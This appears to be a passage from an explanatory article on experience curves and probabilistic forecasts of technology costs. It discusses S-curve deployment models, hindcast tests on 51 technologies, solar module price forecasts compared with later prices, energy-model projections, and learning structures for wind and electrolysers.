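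Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, sets out the model in detail. The growth rate at any moment is

k [1 − (Y/L)^β]

where Y is current deployment, L is the level at which it will eventually saturate, and k is the initial growth rate. The exponent β sets how early growth begins to slow. A value of 2/3 worked well across the technologies, and with it growth has already dropped to 37% of its initial rate when deployment reaches half of its ceiling. The ceiling is hard to estimate while growth is still nearly exponential, as it is for solar. The method therefore starts from the range of values seen in past technologies and updates it with the data for the technology in question.

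Wagenvoort and co-authors tested the method by hindcasting. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome, even when made decades ahead, at 5% of eventual deployment. They forecast that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours (85 billion megawatt-hours) of electricity a year in 2050, with a 90% prediction interval from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours. The central forecast is similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The method is meant for any technology that follows an S-curve.

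The top of the solar interval is 16 times the bottom. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, an exponent of −0.38 would make the median module cost nearly three times as high at the low end of production as at the high end. A Wright's law forecast that treats production as known leaves out this uncertainty. A planner can include it by drawing many deployment paths from the S-curve model, calculating a cost distribution for each, and combining the distributions.

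The S-curve forecasts still treat deployment as if it did not depend on cost, although cheaper panels attract more buyers. They use only past deployment, and Wagenvoort notes that they do not directly account for cost or competition and cannot predict the effect of a policy change. The sample may also favour successes, because it contains only technologies that reached maturity. The S-curve model can supply a baseline for solar production, but a government that wants to know what a subsidy would achieve must separately estimate how much extra production it would cause.

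## Tests on 51 technologies and the solar forecast

Lafond and colleagues tested the method on products ranging from beer and milk to transistors and wind turbines. Most of the data came from a database that Béla Nagy and collaborators had built at the Santa Fe Institute, largely from experience curves in earlier publications. Judging by their names, 36 of the 51 products are bulk chemicals, plastics or synthetic fibres.

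Many of the series record prices because unit costs, the ideal data, are often unavailable. Prices follow costs closely only if profit margins are stable. If a company sells its first units at a loss because it expects its costs to fall with experience, its price will fall more slowly than its cost.

Lafond, Farmer and co-authors started with the 53 technologies from the earlier test of Moore's law. They removed DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow. They also tried to leave out near-duplicates and very long series, though low-density polyethylene and aluminium each appear twice and the milk series covers 78 years. The shortest series, for the sweetener sorbitol, covers eight years.

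### The hindcasts

Each forecast used six consecutive years of data, which contain five yearly changes. Black-and-white televisions have 21 years of data, so the test used years 1 to 6 to forecast the cost in each of years 7 to 21, then years 2 to 7 to forecast each of years 8 to 21, and so on. Each predicted year counts as one forecast, which makes 120 for televisions. With a maximum horizon of 20 years, the lengths of the 51 series imply a total of about 5,980 forecasts.

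A few long series supply most of the forecasts. Milk accounts for 21%, and solar modules, primary aluminium, magnesium, transistors and memory chips bring the total to 60%. The 36 chemicals, plastics and fibres contribute only 26%. At the 20-year horizon, there are only 123 forecasts from seven series, and 53 of them are for milk. The evidence on long horizons is therefore much thinner than one would expect from 51 technologies. However, Lafond and colleagues say that excluding milk and cars, which they measured by performance instead of cost, would not severely affect their main results.

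Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law by dividing the forecast errors of both by the same measure of each product's volatility. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors were in the same direction and of similar size. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, and the researchers gave this little weight because there were few forecasts at those horizons.

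This near-tie counts against Wright's law, because its forecasts were made using actual future production. In practice, production would have to be forecast too, and errors in that forecast could easily outweigh a slight advantage in accuracy. For solar modules, overestimating the yearly growth of log experience by 0.1 for ten years would make the cost forecast 32% too low, and underestimating it by the same amount would make the cost forecast 46% too high.

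Lafond, Farmer and co-authors separately tested whether the forecast ranges had the right width. They divided each error from Wright's law by its predicted size and found where the actual cost fell in the forecast distribution. If the ranges are right, about a tenth of actual costs should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on.

The researchers ran the same test on simulated datasets, using the estimated parameters and a carry-over of 0.19. The real errors were compatible with the simulated ones, both in their distribution and in how they grew with the forecast horizon.

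The simulations account for overlapping forecasts within a series, but they treat shocks to different products as independent. Real chemicals share some shocks, such as a rise in the price of oil, so dozens of chemical series provide less evidence than the same number of independent series would.

### Technologies that did not improve

Selection is a more serious problem. The 53 technologies were those whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, which a forecaster could not have known at the start. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much in real terms as they did 140 years ago, so the paper forecasts fuel prices with a different model, in which prices tend to return to an average.

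Geothermal power shows how much the choice of series can matter. In the 2018 dataset, the cost of geothermal electricity falls by about 5% a year over 26 years, with an exponent of −0.91, or a learning rate of 47%. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, found cost data for 206 of the 514 geothermal plants built over seven decades. They estimate that the cost of building a conventional plant rose by 20% with each doubling of global capacity (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). One reason is that developers used the best sites first.

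The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since one concerns electricity and the other construction. Mueller and colleagues also found that trends differ by country, with construction costs falling by 18% per doubling in the United States and rising by 53% in New Zealand. But anyone who treated the falling series as typical of geothermal power would have badly misjudged the cost of new plants.

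The 2018 test supports the forecast ranges for technologies that keep improving. For a young technology, a planner also has to consider the chance that it will not improve, which the formula does not estimate.

### The solar forecast

Lafond and colleagues estimated the model for solar modules from 41 years of data, which give 40 yearly changes. They assumed that log experience would keep growing by exactly 0.318 a year, which multiplies cumulative production by 24 in ten years. With an exponent of −0.380, the log price changes by −0.380 × 3.18 = −1.21 over the decade, so the median price falls to 30% of its starting level.

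Yearly shocks to the log price have a standard deviation of 0.145. With m = 40 past changes, a horizon of τ = 10 years and a carry-over of 0.19, the forecast variance is 16.6 times the yearly variance, or 0.349, so the standard deviation is 0.59. The 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 × 0.59 = 1.16 on either side of the median log price, which puts the price between 9% and 95% of its starting level. The simpler approximation, which multiplies τ + τ²/m by 1.37, gives 9% to 97%.

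Lafond, Farmer and co-authors compared this with a forecast from Moore's law, for which they estimated a carry-over of 0.23 in the same way. The table shows the results from both sets of parameters at a ten-year horizon.

| | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in log price | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| Standard deviation of yearly shocks | 0.145 | 0.153 |
| Carry-over | 0.19 | 0.23 |
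| Median price after ten years | 30% | 30% |
| 95% prediction interval | 9% to 95% | 9% to 104% |
| Chance that the price does not fall | 2% | 3% |

Lafond and colleagues assumed that experience grows steadily in order to show how similar the laws are. They acknowledged that most experts expected solar deployment to slow.

### What happened to solar prices

The published forecast ran to 2025. Lafond and colleagues do not state the last year of their price series, but their preprint dates from September 2017, so the last full year of data must be 2016 or earlier.

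Farmer and Lafond's Moore's law forecast has a more definite starting point, the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, and implies a median of about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical module cost in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or 26 cents per watt. The forecast was very close for one made ten years ahead.

A Wright's law forecast can use the 30% annual growth in solar deployment that Baumgärtner and Farmer describe as consistent with historical trends. Ten years at that rate would multiply experience by about 14. With the exponent of −0.38, the median forecast for 2023 would then be 30 cents, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 94 cents. If experience had grown only tenfold, the median would be 34 cents. The actual price is somewhat below both medians and well inside the interval.

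This is only a rough check. The 2013 and 2023 prices come from different series, and differences in how they adjust for inflation could shift the comparison by a few cents. The exponent probably also reflects some prices from after 2013. The interval is wide enough to include even a slight rise in price.

Later data also suggest that prices fell a little faster than the 2018 estimate implies. The *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics*, an industry report, gives a learning rate for module prices of 26% for 1976 to 2025 in its 2026 edition, according to an article reposted by Human Progress. The rate was 24.9% in the 15th edition, two editions earlier, and Lafond and colleagues estimated 23%. The roadmap's price series and estimation method may differ from theirs, so only the rise between editions is good evidence that recent prices were below the earlier curve. Some of the recent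 fall in prices may reflect thinner profit margins, because prices can drop faster than costs when manufacturers compete.

### Comparison with energy models and experts

Way and colleagues ran hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. As in the 2018 test, they treated actual deployment as known. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the data were few and volatile, but their intervals were wide enough to reflect this.

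They also looked at the integrated assessment models that researchers use to work out how the world could meet climate targets. In one comparison project, nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, costs falling at 2.6% a year drop to 77% of their original level, compared with 20% at the actual rate.

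Comparing these projections with the hindcasts gives the experience curve an advantage, because the hindcasts used actual deployment and the models did not. Modellers also present their results as projections under stated assumptions, not as forecasts. But a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 used an ordinary experience curve without data on later deployment. Way and colleagues report that it was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by these models or the International Energy Agency.

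Many of the models themselves contained an experience curve. Modellers had also limited how fast deployment could grow and set floors below which a technology's cost could not fall, partly to stop the models from building solar plants implausibly fast. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors and leave them out.

They then used the forecasts to estimate the cost of the whole energy system under three scenarios. A rapid move to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with continuing with fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. Forecasts based on Moore's law led to similar conclusions, so the result does not depend on the assumption that production causes costs to fall.

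The gap between models and experience curves has narrowed since then. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Clean technology cost projections*, compiled projections from 114 studies and wrote that many were still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. In 85% of the scenarios, solar cost more than in their median forecast, mostly because the scenarios started from outdated costs. Once they corrected the starting costs, most scenarios were close to the median forecast. For wind, the scenarios and forecasts already agreed well. The scenarios still covered a much narrower range of costs than the probabilistic forecasts, so a planner who treated the spread of scenarios as a prediction interval would be overconfident.

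Experts can also supply probabilities directly. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took forecasts that experts had made in various past years for six energy technologies, generated forecasts for the same technologies from Wright's and Moore's laws, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. For costs in 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

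However, both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. If the models had been well calibrated and the technologies independent, the models' medians should have been too high about half the time. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn that they studied one period and that the technologies' costs are correlated. A single run of good years for clean energy could have produced the whole pattern. The pattern is still a reason not to treat the lower end of a forecast range as a remote possibility.

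### Parts that learn at different rates

An experience curve for a whole wind farm combines the cost of the turbine with installation and all other costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the two. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. If both trends continue, the median cost of electricity from wind will reach about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35.

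A single curve would not account for this floor. Suppose turbines make up half the cost of a wind farm today. If turbine costs fall by 4% a year and other costs stay constant, the total after 27 years is 67% of today's. Total investment costs fell by about 3% a year in the past, when turbines made up more of the total, and extrapolating that rate gives 44%.

This floor comes from an observed lack of progress, unlike the floors in the older energy models. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines cost less per unit of power but are harder to install. The floor would fall if developers found a better way to build wind farms. There is also little direct evidence that splitting the cost into components gives better forecasts of the final electricity price. The researchers compared their component model with simpler models of the total, but had too little data for a statistically significant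 result.

Baumgärtner and Farmer had a similar problem deciding whose experience to count. Chinese wind turbines now cost about a third as much as Western ones, so each group might have its own curve. With only two short series, the researchers could not tell whether separate curves would forecast better than one global curve, and they chose the global curve for simplicity.

Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this choice can matter for electrolysers. Of the two main commercial types, alkaline electrolysers had a cumulative capacity of 22.6 gigawatts by 2024, mostly in the chemical industry, while the newer proton exchange membrane (PEM) type had 1.1 gigawatts. Atouife and Jenkins assumed a learning rate of 20% and asked what it would take to cut the cost of the PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt.

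At that learning rate, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings of experience, or almost ninefold growth. If the cost of PEM stacks depends only on their own production, halving it requires about 9 gigawatts of new capacity and $3 billion of spending on stacks. If both types share one curve, experience starts at nearly 24 gigawatts, and the same reduction requires about $60 billion. Reaching $100 per kilowatt would require 287 gigawatts of new capacity with separate curves, but 6,180 gigawatts with a shared one.

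These are calculations from assumptions, not tests against data. Using the same learning rate for both curves exaggerates the difference. If PEM production has grown faster than the combined total, PEM's own experience has doubled more often over the same price history, so an estimate from PEM data alone would give a lower learning rate. The initial stock of experience affects the exponent for milk in much the same way.

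Costs also depend on where learning happens, particularly for installation and supporting equipment, which make up most of the cost of an electrolysis project. Atouife and Jenkins find a difference of about $215 per kilowatt between purely local and fully global learning for the United States in 2030. For a plant running half the time, that difference adds about 41 cents per kilogram to the cost of hydrogen. Hydrogen from American natural gas often costs about a dollar per kilogram.

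The formula uses a fixed definition of experience, so the prediction interval leaves out uncertainty about that definition. Atouife and Jenkins recommend repeating a forecast with several plausible learning structures. For a technology as young as PEM electrolysis, the choice of structure could easily matter more than the carry-over of shocks.
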